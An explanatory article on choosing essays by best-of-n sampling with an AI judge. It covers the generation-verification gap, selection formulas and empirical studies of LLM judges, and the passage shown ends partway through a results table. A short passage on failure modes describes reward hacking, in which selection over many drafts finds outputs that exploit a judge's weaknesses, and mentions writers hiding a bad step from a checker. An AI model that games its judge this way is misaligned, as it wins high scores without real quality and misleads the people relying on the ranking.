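# Choosing Essays with an AI Judge: Generation, Discrimination and Best-of-n Selection

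## What is an AI-assisted essay search?

An AI-assisted essay search is a way of getting a good essay by having a language model choose it from many. For example, someone who wants an essay on whether voting should be compulsory might give a language model the question sixteen times. The model picks each word partly by chance, so it writes sixteen different essays. Several open with Australia, one builds on the idea of consent, and a couple stray from their argument halfway through. A second model, or the same model with new instructions, reads and ranks all sixteen, and the person keeps the top one. The search doesn't make the writing model any better at writing, so any improvement comes from the choice.

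Papers use a muddle of names for the parts of this arrangement. Here the *generator* is whatever produces the candidate essays, whether that is one model answering sixteen times or sixteen people. The *judge* is the model that scores or ranks them (papers also say verifier, validator, discriminator or critic). The candidates together make up the *pool*. Drawing n candidates for one prompt and keeping the judge's favourite is *best-of-n*, so the voting example is best-of-16. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the procedure in one line. For a prompt x the generator draws essays y₁ to yₙ, and the procedure returns

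y* = argmax r(x, yᵢ),

which means the essay yᵢ with the highest score r from the judge. It needs no extra training and works with almost any model, which is much of its appeal.

The score r often comes from a *reward model*, a judge trained on human preferences. In the training that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes, each example contains a prompt and two responses, and the model learns to rank the one people preferred above the other. For *LitBench* (2025), Fein, Russo and colleagues trained such judges on 43,827 pairs of stories. An ordinary chat model can also produce the score, without special training, if it is given a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. For the voting essays, the rubric might include whether the essay answers the question, whether it meets the best objection, and whether a reader would finish it.

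Judges evaluate essays in two main ways. A *pointwise score* is a number given to one essay on its own, such as 7 out of 10. A *pairwise comparison* picks the better of two essays. Scoring sixteen essays takes 16 pointwise scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair when it had a model choose among its own short stories, and kept the story that won the largest share of its comparisons.

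### Searching human writing and searching AI drafts

Sometimes the essays already exist and the task is to find the good ones. In *Artificial-Artificial Intelligence*, Hudson, who edits the online fiction magazine *Mythaxis*, reports publishing 99 stories and rejecting roughly twenty times as many, after reading every one. For about a year, the magazine tried to predict the editor's choices with statistical text-analysis tools (not language models). Hudson would accept about seven stories in a submission window. The tools would accept as many as half the submissions, but usually reject the ones Hudson chose.

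For writers, the same problem is obscurity. In *What if self-promotion didn't matter anymore?*, the blogger Philosophy bear (2026) complained that a writer's chances depend on self-promotion as well as on the writing, and proposed an experiment on the review contest that Scott Alexander runs on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's readers score the entries, and many entrants have little or no audience. Astral Codex Ten's *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* lists an essay on Joan of Arc first and one on Alpha School second. If a model could predict such results from the text alone, it could do some of the sifting for readers.

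*Getting Claude to rank the Inkhaven bloggers* describes one such search, over posts from a writing residency where members publish a blog post every day for thirty days. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the posts in batches of eight, seeing only the first 4,000 characters of each post. A statistical model related to the Elo chess rating system then combined the batch rankings into one table. The search cost about $40. The person running it had a post in second place and ran another round of comparisons in the hope that it would reach first, but it fell to tenth.

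The other kind of search, like the voting example, starts with no essays. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern describes a prompt that has a model brainstorm many options, rank them and select from them. Gwern thinks models are finally good enough that a person can curate good material from their output, including for nonfiction essays.

These two searches draw on very different pools. The size of a slush pile (the publisher's word for unsolicited submissions) depends on how many people send something in, and the submissions vary wildly. A pool of AI drafts can be as big as the budget allows, but one model wrote all of them, so they may vary much less. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote twenty essays for the Estonian school-leaving exam, and an AI grader gave nineteen of them the full 27 points.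 The twentieth lost a point for spelling. The same grader's scores for 764 student essays clearly varied, with an average of 18.2, while human graders gave those essays an average of 13.95. A judge that gives nineteen drafts the same mark has no basis for choosing among them. Some of this uniformity surely comes from the exam's marking scheme, which tops out at a level that suits school-leavers, and a judge comparing the drafts in pairs might well find differences.

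People can also search a mix of human and AI writing, but an AI judge may then favour the AI writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters who did not know who had written each story found human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, with the AI stories ahead on only two of eleven dimensions. The AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories. A contest that used such a judge on mixed entries would tend to promote the AI-written ones for reasons its readers don't share.

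### Why an essay has no answer key

Best-of-n is easiest to trust when someone can check the winner. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points to tasks that are much quicker to check than to solve, such as sudoku. Programs become easy to check once someone has written good test cases, and competition maths problems once someone has the answer key. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, but there is still one correct answer. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

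Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train a model on, and they apply equally well to whether a search will work: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from worse to better. With an AI judge, essays can be checked quickly and in large numbers. They can also be ranked, unlike answers in most benchmarks, which are simply right or wrong. But people don't agree on what makes an essay good, and the judge's scores don't track quality closely.

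The lack of agreement is partly due to disagreement among people. Motwani and colleagues cite a study of creative writing in which even expert raters reached only about 0.6 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, questions whether any judge of creative writing, human or machine, can be called reliable where people have no consensus.

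Some questions about a text have more objective answers than others. Motwani and colleagues contrast the question of whether health advice lists all the side effects of a treatment it suggests with the question of whether a story has a clear plot structure. An essay raises both kinds of question. Its dates and figures can be checked with some effort, but its structure, its voice and the worth of its main idea have to be judged.

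Passing a good set of tests establishes a fact about a program, but ranking an essay first of sixteen only gives the judge's opinion of it, so it matters what the judge was assessing.

### Three things "good" can mean

*Reader approval* is how much readers like a piece, as measured by votes, ratings or sales. In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, Philosophy bear uses "quality" in this sense, for what people popularly regard as good. He reserves "true quality" for a piece's real aesthetic and intellectual value, and remarks that crowds sometimes have atrocious taste. The Inkhaven ranking also aimed at reader approval, specifically within the rationalist community, the circle around the forum LessWrong. Its prompt told Claude to predict whether a typical member of that community would vote to read more of the same.

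Under *expert judgement*, a good essay is one that skilled critics rate highly. The *AI Philosophy Competition* uses this standard. Entrants can submit up to three mostly AI-written philosophy essays by 31 October 2026, and a committee of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will pick the winners. People can disagree about who counts as an expert, so Philosophy bear suggests looking for ten or twenty people whose collective judgement the contest's readers would rank above their own.

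*Soundness* is whether the claims are true and the arguments hold, which a vote can't settle. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist, filled in by several AI models, certifying that the factual claims are accurate, the logic is consistent, the central idea is novel and the writing is readable. Accuracy and consistency are part of soundness. Readability is closer to reader approval, and experts are best placed to recognize novelty because it requires knowing what people have already said.

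Suppose there are two essays on rent control. Essay A follows one family through an eviction, is funny in places, and has a new idea about why tenants stay put, but its key figure is a ten-year rise in rents misreported as a yearly one. Essay B has correct figures and valid arguments, but it repeats the textbook in dry, legalistic prose. Readers prefer A, though B is easily the sounder essay. A panel of housing economists could prefer either one, because some would consider A's error disqualifying and others would think a wrong number is easier to fix than a missing idea. A judge that predicts any one of these verdicts very well may predict another poorly.

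In *What is good writing?*, the blogger jonasmoman concludes that an article that turns out to transform its field could accurately be judged a worse essay than a brilliantly crafted piece about something simple. jonasmoman had pasted essays into several Gemini and Claude models with a bare prompt about a writing contest. The smaller models seemed to favour the essay as art, while the larger reasoning models seemed to lean towards analysis but still favoured expressive prose. This was one person's impression, not a measurement, but if it is right, someone who switches judges may change what counts as "good" in their search without noticing.

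### The central claim, and what it depends on

The case for AI-assisted essay search rests on a claim Philosophy bear made in June 2026, that AI might be "considerably better at spotting something people will love to read than producing ..." Philosophy bear argued from human examples. Someone watching a chess game can recognize that a player is far stronger than they are without being able to play as well. As a novice philosopher, Philosophy bear could tell that a good lecturer was better than a hapless graduate student, but could not match either. Philosophy bear tested the idea within days and reported that an AI ranking of contest essays agreed closely with the readers' ranking.

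Philosophy bear credits the idea to Michael O. Church, who answers the question of whether AI can read or write literary fiction with "Read yes, write no" in his essay *AI Can Save Literature, and Publishing Can't*. Church says models can easily tell unpublishable work from publishable work and can sometimes identify pieces fit for elite publication, but cannot tell an excellent novel from this era's *Ulysses*. That would be enough for a publisher sorting through two thousand manuscripts, but less helpful to someone choosing among sixteen competent drafts.

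Researchers have found the same asymmetry in other tasks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls it a recurring finding that models verify solutions more easily than they generate them, and says that best-of-n relies on this. The reference page *Generator-Validator Gap* collects papers on the pattern, though much of the direct evidence it lists comes from maths problems, which, unlike essays, have definite correct answers.

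Whether a model judges essays better than it writes them matters more when it selects from its own drafts than when it selects from submitted essays. Selecting from submissions only requires good judgment. To improve on its own drafts, the model must judge somewhat better than it writes, because if it always wrote as well as it could judge, it would find no draft better than the rest.

Even if the claim is true, a search can fail in three ways. First, the pool may contain nothing good, in which case even a perfect judge can't pick a good essay. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the term "coverage" for, roughly, how likely the generator is to produce high-quality responses. At Hudson's acceptance rate of about one in twenty-one, sixteen stories drawn at random from the *Mythaxis* submissions would include at least one acceptable story about 54% of the time. If a model writes a superb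 essay once in a thousand attempts, sixteen independent drafts will include one less than 2% of the time.

A search can also fail because the judge doesn't recognise a good essay among the candidates. The narrative survey reports that AI ratings agree well with human ones when ranking story-writing systems, but that the correlation is only moderate to weak for individual stories, and a search has to choose between individual pieces. *Novel idea generation in LLMs* describes a test in which models generated research ideas and picked the best. The experimenter didn't think the picks were great, and the models' judgement seemed to be part of the bottleneck. The test used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok 3, so it is weak evidence about current models. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* gives a more recent anecdote, in which a critic's first impression was that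 the results were not slop but not especially good either, while ChatGPT rated them very highly.

The last way the search can fail is that the judge's errors decide which essay wins. An essay can rank first because it is good or because it has a feature the judge overrates, and the ranking doesn't show which. jonasmoman noticed that the reasoning models overrated formal notation, so that a simple idea expressed formally beat a complex one in plain words. This bias does no harm among sixteen drafts on compulsory voting if, as is perhaps the case, none uses notation, but a few drafts among ten thousand will, and the judge will favor them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a larger n raises the chance of a strong response but may also make it easier to find one that exploits the judge's errors. This is usually called reward hacking, which Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting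 the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define as reaching a high estimated reward by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses, without any real improvement. Philosophy bear concedes that the errors in the contest experiment were neither random nor independent.

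## Is judging an essay easier than writing one?

People who say that judging is easier than writing can mean three different things:

1. Judging is easier than writing in general, whoever or whatever does it.
2. A particular model judges essays better than it writes them.
3. A model that writes several essays and picks one ends up, on average, with a better essay than if it had written only one.

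Selecting among drafts can help a model even if it writes far better than it judges. Suppose a model writes very good essays on compulsory voting but is a dreadful judge, and the only fault it can spot is an argument that breaks off halfway. If two of its sixteen drafts break off, discarding them raises the average quality of the drafts it chooses from. A superb critic, however, gains nothing from selection if its sixteen drafts all come out the same.

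For a model to gain from choosing among its own drafts, the drafts must differ in quality and the model must rank them better than chance. This is a much weaker requirement than being better at judging essays than at writing them.

### The argument from search

The usual argument that judging is easier is that a writer has to search for a good essay among all the texts they could write, nearly all of which are bad. Even with only ten plausible words at each point, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible thousand-word essays. A judge only has to evaluate the one or sixteen it is given. Motwani and colleagues think the asymmetry grows in creative writing, because a story has to be new as well as good, and finding something new takes search.

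*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same argument for logical deduction. Someone solving a problem has to find a chain of inferences from the premises to the conclusion, while someone checking the solution only has to confirm that each step follows. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives a more mechanical reason to expect a difference in language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can go wrong at each one, while a verdict can be as short as "true" or "false".

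This shows that the judge has fewer options to consider, but not that it chooses well among them, since a random choice would also produce a verdict. An essay also can't be checked step by step like a proof, because it can be dull even if each paragraph looks fine.

The conjecture that P ≠ NP is a formal version of this intuition. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution. Because the conjecture only covers problems whose solutions are quick to check, it doesn't show that checking is easier than solving in general, and it leaves open whether essays are easy to check.

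For some problems, checking a solution is harder than producing one. It is easy to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. For example, the program can print "hello" and finish. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

A method for checking whether programs halt doesn't need to work on every program. Someone who has asked for a program that halts has only one to check, and if they can't tell whether it halts, they can ask for a plainer one. Similarly, an essay judge doesn't have to settle the worth of every possible essay. With sixteen drafts to choose from, it can reject the ones it can't follow, though it may then reject a difficult but excellent essay along with the muddled ones.

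Rejecting bad work is less reliable as a safeguard when the writer is trying to fool the checker. Reviewing a scientific paper looks easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. To confirm that an essay contains no errors, a judge has to check every sentence, and a writer who wants to hide one bad step can choose where to put it. People who think judging is easier reply that a judge can get help, because once a critic points to the bad step, others can usually see that it is bad. Jury trials are a discouraging precedent, since lawyers spend days pointing out flaws in each other's cases and juries still have a reputation for getting things wrong. People disagree about how much such help can do for work that few can assess, including AI alignment research. It seems likely to help a fair amount with an ordinary essay on voting.

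### Where essays fall

Wei compares tasks that range from very easy to very hard to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. At the other end, a claim such as "everyone should eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to make but years to test.

The qualities of an essay fall across this whole range. Two thousand words might take a day to write and ten minutes to read, so a reader can quickly find out whether the essay is boring, confused or off the question. Checking the facts takes longer. Wei cites Brandolini's law, which says that it takes far more energy to refute bullshit than to produce it. The main thesis may be as hard to test as the diet. If a draft predicts that compulsory voting would make British parties more moderate, no judge can find out whether that is true before the essay is due.

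Preparation can make checking easier even without a full answer key. In Wei's example, a list of famous Dutch footballers helps check answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", though a checker must still look up the obscure ones. For compulsory voting, someone could collect the turnout figures, fines and main studies, and check all sixteen drafts against the same sheet. This would help them find a wrong figure for Australia, but not judge the draft that argues from consent.

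Judging is easier than writing for some parts of an essay and harder for others. Even where it is easier in principle, a given model may be bad at it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites one such result from software testing, in which models were better at generating test oracles (rules for what a program's correct output is) than at classifying which oracles were correct.

### The early evidence against AI judges

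In 2023 and 2024, one could reasonably argue that language models were worse at judging than at writing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thirteen language datasets, covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. Each task had two forms. In one, the model wrote an answer and crowd workers judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model chose the correct answer from several options. Workers also did the multiple-choice task and rated answers written by people.

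On ten of the thirteen datasets, at least one of the two models did better than humans at producing answers but worse at choosing between them. On seven, both models did. GPT-4's choices also got much worse as the errors in the wrong options became subtler. On one summarisation task, it picked the right summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were far off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high. The researchers also asked the models questions about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story contained only one design.

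The experiment compared models with people, so it doesn't show that models write better than they judge. Its hypothesis was that a person who writes as well as the model will understand the writing better than the model does. A model can judge worse than people and still judge better than it writes. In the same paper's image tests, the image systems chose the right picture less often than people did, but they still chose a right picture more often than they drew one.

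Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, put the two abilities on one scale. A model answered each question several times. Its score for generating, S_gen, was the quality of one of those answers taken at random, and its score for discriminating, S_disc, was the quality of the answer it picked as the best. They then looked at

S_disc − S_gen,

which is positive when the model's pick beats a random one. They ran this on fourteen models and four kinds of task: maths word problems, trivia, questions that invite false answers, and open-ended instructions.

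Only two of 56 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. Both gains were small and on trivia, where LLaMA-2 70B went from 53.2% to 56.4% and GPT-3.5 from 67.1% to 69.2%. LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on the same trivia, so picking at random would have done much better. On the open-ended instructions, the closest of the four tasks to essay writing, GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten, and picking lowered the mark by 0.06 on average. Adding more worked examples to the prompt, or adding reasoning to the examples, made little difference.

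This is a fairly severe test of whether picking from several answers beats taking a single one. Jiang and colleagues deliberately sampled answers that the model considered highly probable, which may have left little difference between them. GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% of the maths problems right, so picking could add at most 6.4 points. The statistical test also assumed by default that picking doesn't help, and failing to reject that assumption doesn't prove it. When the researchers replaced the wrong trivia answers with answers to different questions, which are easier to spot, the models picked much better.

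The strongest models in the experiment did gain slightly on nearly every task. LLaMA-3 70B Instruct, for example, went from 8.60 to 8.79 on the open-ended instructions. Jiang and colleagues noticed that more capable models tended to gain more. Since all these models are now old and weak, this trend is probably more informative today than the average.

### What later studies found

Later results are more favourable to AI judges, at least where there is a right answer. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard maths problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, their verdicts matched those of human annotators more often than their steps were correct. This comparison can be misleading, because a model that gets 20% of its steps right could score 80% as a checker by rejecting every step. It means more where most of the steps are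 right, because a model that approved every step would only match its own success rate.

Several studies have also found that models that are better at a task are better at judging it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.795 for maths, 0.708 for general knowledge and 0.899 for code. These correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show whether any one model judges better than it writes. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) draws the same distinction, noting that the better judges in a set of models can also be the better generators even if each model's two abilities don't match.

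*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested when better solvers are also better checkers, using fifteen models in both roles on twelve benchmarks. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with solving ability. On easy problems extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only past a certain threshold. Strong models' mistakes were also harder to detect than weak models'. If essays work the same way, the faults left in models' drafts will get harder to see as the models learn to write better, and the judge will have to improve for its choices to stay as useful as they were.

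Models seem to recognise facts before they can produce them. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the original facts faster than the ability to confirm them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither confirm nor state facts about events that had little written about them. When more had been written, they could confirm the facts, and when plenty had been written, they could do both.

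In the same experiment, when the researchers replaced an old fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A model like this, used as an essay judge, would pass an essay with an outdated turnout figure as readily as one with the current figure, even though it would get the figure right when writing.

Models can also reject their own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports 3,951 tests of whether ten models agree with their own output when they evaluate it. Agreement varied with the model and the kind of test. In one case, Gemini 2.5 produced an example to fit a list of attributes, then judged that it didn't fit them all. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model was wrong when it wrote the output or when it judged it.

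None of these tasks is much like writing an essay. Davidson and colleagues call the gap between judging and producing art "aesthetic", a separate kind of gap that they say is hard to measure objectively. But they cite evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without being able to match them.

The writer Jasmine Sun goes further, arguing in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026) that a model may not yet be able to write a good story but can already evaluate one. Sun reports that Claude, given a personal rubric, became as good an editor as many humans. Sun also cites a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, and reads it as showing that expert and AI judges agreed closely when they graded stories against fourteen criteria. However, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite work by Chakrabarty and colleagues for nearly the opposite finding,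 that model judges agree poorly with professional writers. Sun's success is encouraging, but it is one writer's experience, and it depended on teaching the model that writer's taste.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment offers more direct evidence that skill at writing and skill at judging can diverge. They tested two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. The model at each stage wrote short stories for ten prompts and judged pairs of stories written by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models were 7 to 9% less surprising per token than those from the raw text predictor, as measured by a model from the other family. For Zephyr, the drop was 24 to 25%.

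When the models were asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point, on the best estimate. With only ten prompts the result is uncertain, and for the most unequal pairs the data can't rule out a shift of about five points. Still, this is good news for anyone hoping that a model will pick the least formulaic of its own drafts, since the training that made the drafts formulaic seems to have barely changed the model's judgement.

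Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every model passed when asked which text was better, but all the trained judges failed when asked which was "more creative", and one preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. These models have 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it would be surprising if a leading model made the same mistake. But the result shows that a judge's choice can depend heavily on a single word in its instructions.

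*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports that an AI judge sorted 300 pieces of creative writing, half of them creative and half not, and got 51% right, barely better than guessing. The judge called only three pieces creative, and all three were. It was useless for sorting the full set, but someone who wanted a single creative piece could have taken any of those three. Picking one winner is plainly a different task from grading every piece, though three pieces are too few to prove much.

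### When picking beats taking one

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formal account of what picking requires. Let x be a prompt and y an essay. The generator f writes y with probability f(y|x), and u(x, y) is the essay's true quality. J(f) is the average quality of what f writes, taken over prompts and essays. A judge g gives each essay a score û_g(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight that is zero or more. For example, w might be 1 for every essay scoring at least 7 and 0 for the rest. Selection then replaces the generator with a reweighted version of itself:

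f[w(û_g)](y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(û_g(x, y)).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so an essay becomes more likely if the judge gives it a higher weight than the others. The generation-verification gap is the rise in average quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a sum about babysitting wages. A model answers it five times and gets it right three times, an accuracy of 60%. The judge approves two of the right answers and one wrong one, and rejects the other right answer. Even with this weak judge, accuracy among the approved answers is 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

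A line of algebra shows why it worked. For a single prompt, the average quality after reweighting is E[wu]/E[w], where E means the average over the generator's essays. Subtracting the original average E[u] gives

gap = (E[wu] − E[w]·E[u]) / E[w] = Cov(w, u) / E[w].

Cov(w, u), the covariance of weight and quality, is positive when better essays tend to get higher weights. In the babysitting example, E[wu] is 0.4 and both E[w] and E[u] are 0.6, so the covariance is 0.04 and the gap is 0.04/0.6, or 6.7 points again. If all the essays are equally good, or the judge gives them all the same score, the covariance is zero and picking achieves nothing. The AI judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* came close to this, giving every AI-written story an identical score on some dimensions, even when different models had written them.

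The formula does not compare the judge's skill at judging with the generator's skill at writing. The judge can even be the weaker model. When Song and colleagues had Llama-2 13B judge maths answers from the larger Llama-2 70B, accuracy rose by 2.6 points. But when Qwen-2 0.5B judged answers from Qwen-2 72B, accuracy fell by 4.1 points. A strong judge helps a weak writer far more than a strong writer. With Qwen-2 72B as the judge, selection raised the 0.5B model's accuracy by 24.9 points but its own by only 2.4 points.

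Motwani and colleagues define the gap for best-of-n directly. They write Q(x, y) for quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare two averages:

Ḡ = E[Q(x, y)], the expected quality of one essay,

V̄⁽ᴺ⁾ = E[Q(x, y_i*)], the expected quality of the essay y_i* that the model ranks first of N.

The model has a gap if V̄⁽ᴺ⁾ − Ḡ is above zero for some N. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) had already compared the same two things, an average sample and the best of N according to a discriminator. Motwani and colleagues call V̄ the model's "self-verification ability", which is a little misleading, because V̄ also depends on how well the model writes. A model that wrote brilliantly but picked at random would have a high V̄, equal to its Ḡ. Motwani and colleagues found a positive gap for small models choosing among their own stories. Such a gap means that a model's picks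 beat its average draft, but it doesn't mean that the model is a better critic than writer.

The simplest case is two drafts. Suppose that the better draft beats the other by d points on average, and that the judge picks the better one with probability p, regardless of how far apart they are. Then picking adds

(p − ½) · d

to the expected quality. If two drafts typically differ by one point out of ten and the judge is right 60% of the time, the gain is a tenth of a point. At 50% the gain is zero, and below that the judge does harm.

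A judge that is right more often than chance can still choose worse drafts on average than a coin flip would, because real judges are more reliable on some pairs than others. For example, a judge might be right about nine pairs of drafts that differ by 0.1 points and wrong about one pair that differs by two points. It is right 90% of the time but loses more quality on that pair than it gains on the other nine. The covariance formula accounts for this by weighting each choice by the difference in quality between the drafts. The judge also has to be right when comparing drafts for the same prompt.

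Song and colleagues' experiments show that even when a task is easy to check, models can gain little from checking their own answers. They gave Qwen-2 models 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are easy to check. The three smaller models gained nothing from checking their own answers, while the 72B model, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles on a single try, gained another 17 percentage points. On maths word problems, the smallest models also mostly failed to gain. Among larger models, the gain as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in training, provided that the method of checking was stable.

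Trivia showed almost no gap at any size. Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise facts that they can't produce, but they gave the model the right answer and asked whether it was right. In the trivia test, the model had to pick the right answer from its own attempts, and a model that can't produce a fact will seldom have it among them. Likewise, an essay judge that knows the correct turnout figure is of little use if all sixteen drafts get it wrong.

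### How a model can recognise an essay it seldom writes

It may still seem odd that a model could recognize a good essay when it hardly ever writes one.

One reason is that a good essay takes many good choices in a row. Suppose an essay on compulsory voting needs ten things to go right, such as a fresh opening, a fair statement of the other side and an ending that doesn't repeat the introduction, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right in only about 11% of its drafts, but among sixteen drafts there is about an 84% chance that at least one does. The judge only has to recognize that this finished draft has fewer flaws than the others, without making any of the ten choices itself.

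In a real essay the choices aren't independent, since a bad thesis tends to spoil everything after it, and a judge won't notice every fault. But the basic mechanism still works. The model has a low probability of writing an excellent draft on any one attempt, and choosing the top-ranked of several drafts raises the probability of getting one.

Selection can't produce an essay that the generator would never write. In Song and colleagues' formula, it multiplies f(y|x) by a weight, so a probability of zero stays at zero however much the judge would have liked the essay. Training can push an essay's probability towards zero. Song and colleagues found that when a model trained repeatedly on its own approved maths answers, the gap shrank almost to nothing within two or three rounds, and its answers became less varied. The same may happen to a chat model whose training has made its prose more predictable.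 It might still prefer the strange and wonderful essay on voting if somebody showed it one, but it could write thousands of drafts without producing it.

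## How much can choosing the best of n essays add?

Choosing among drafts adds more when there are more of them, when they differ more in quality, and when the judge ranks them better. If true quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, a short formula gives the average gain over taking a single draft:

gain = r × s × e(n).

The *within-prompt correlation*, r, is how closely the judge's scores track true quality among drafts for the same prompt. It is 0 for a judge that does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of true quality in the pool. If s is one point out of ten, about two-thirds of the drafts are within a point of the average. The term e(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

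To derive the formula, suppose that the drafts on compulsory voting have an average quality of m. Suppose also that quality and score are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and a straight line relates them. Then drafts that score z standard deviations above average have an average quality of

m + r·s·z.

The judge keeps the draft with the highest z, and the highest of n values of z is e(n) on average. The winner's expected quality is therefore m + r·s·e(n), compared with m for a single draft.

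The winner's score overstates its quality because part of its lead is luck. With r = 0.5 and sixteen drafts, the winner scores 1.77 standard deviations above the average draft, but its true quality is only 0.88 standard deviations above average.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, while studying how an AI agent should choose between computer programs. They point out that it is the breeder's equation from genetics. Breeders use the equation to predict how much selection will improve a herd, based on how strictly they select, how accurately they assess each animal, and how much the animals vary.

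### What more drafts buy

For each pool size, the table gives e(n) and the gain in points if r is 0.5 and s is one point out of ten.

| Drafts (n) | e(n) | Gain if r = 0.5 and s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The second draft adds 0.28 points, while the seventeenth adds about 0.014. If the judge scores each draft once, going from 16 drafts to 1,000 takes about 62 times as much computation and multiplies the gain by only 1.8. If the judge compares every pair instead, the number of comparisons rises from 120 to 499,500.

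The winner's rank among all the essays the generator might write also shows the diminishing returns. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) puts the winner, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way up the judge's own ranking. That is already 94% for the best of sixteen, and 99.9% for the best of a thousand. Ties can only lower these figures.

Better judging has no such diminishing returns, since doubling r doubles the gain at any n. To compare judges, it helps to convert r into the chance p that the judge picks the better of two drafts:

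p = ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

A judge with r = 0.5 picks the better essay in about two pairs out of three. Lee and colleagues compare a judge that is right 61.5% of the time (r = 0.35) with one that is right 79.4% of the time (r = 0.80). The weaker judge needs 907 candidates to match the stronger one with eight. Unless drafts cost very little, it is usually better to spend the money on a better judge.

The formula is less reliable for large n. Marks out of ten have an upper limit, unlike a bell curve, so if the average draft gets 8 and s is one point, no draft can be 3.24 standard deviations above average. The judge's largest errors may not follow a bell curve either, and with thousands of drafts they can determine which one is chosen. But if a model occasionally writes something far better than a bell curve would predict, a large pool adds more than the table suggests.

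### Testing the formula

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers, two from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with a reference score for each answer's quality.

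Landesberg's main measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick).

A judge that picks at random has a recovery of 0%, and one that always finds the best answer has 100%. By the formula, the judge gains r × s × e(n) and a perfect judge gains s × e(n), so recovery should equal r whatever the number of drafts. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, which predicts a recovery of 27%. Actual recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

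Landesberg also tried five judges on a sample of 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
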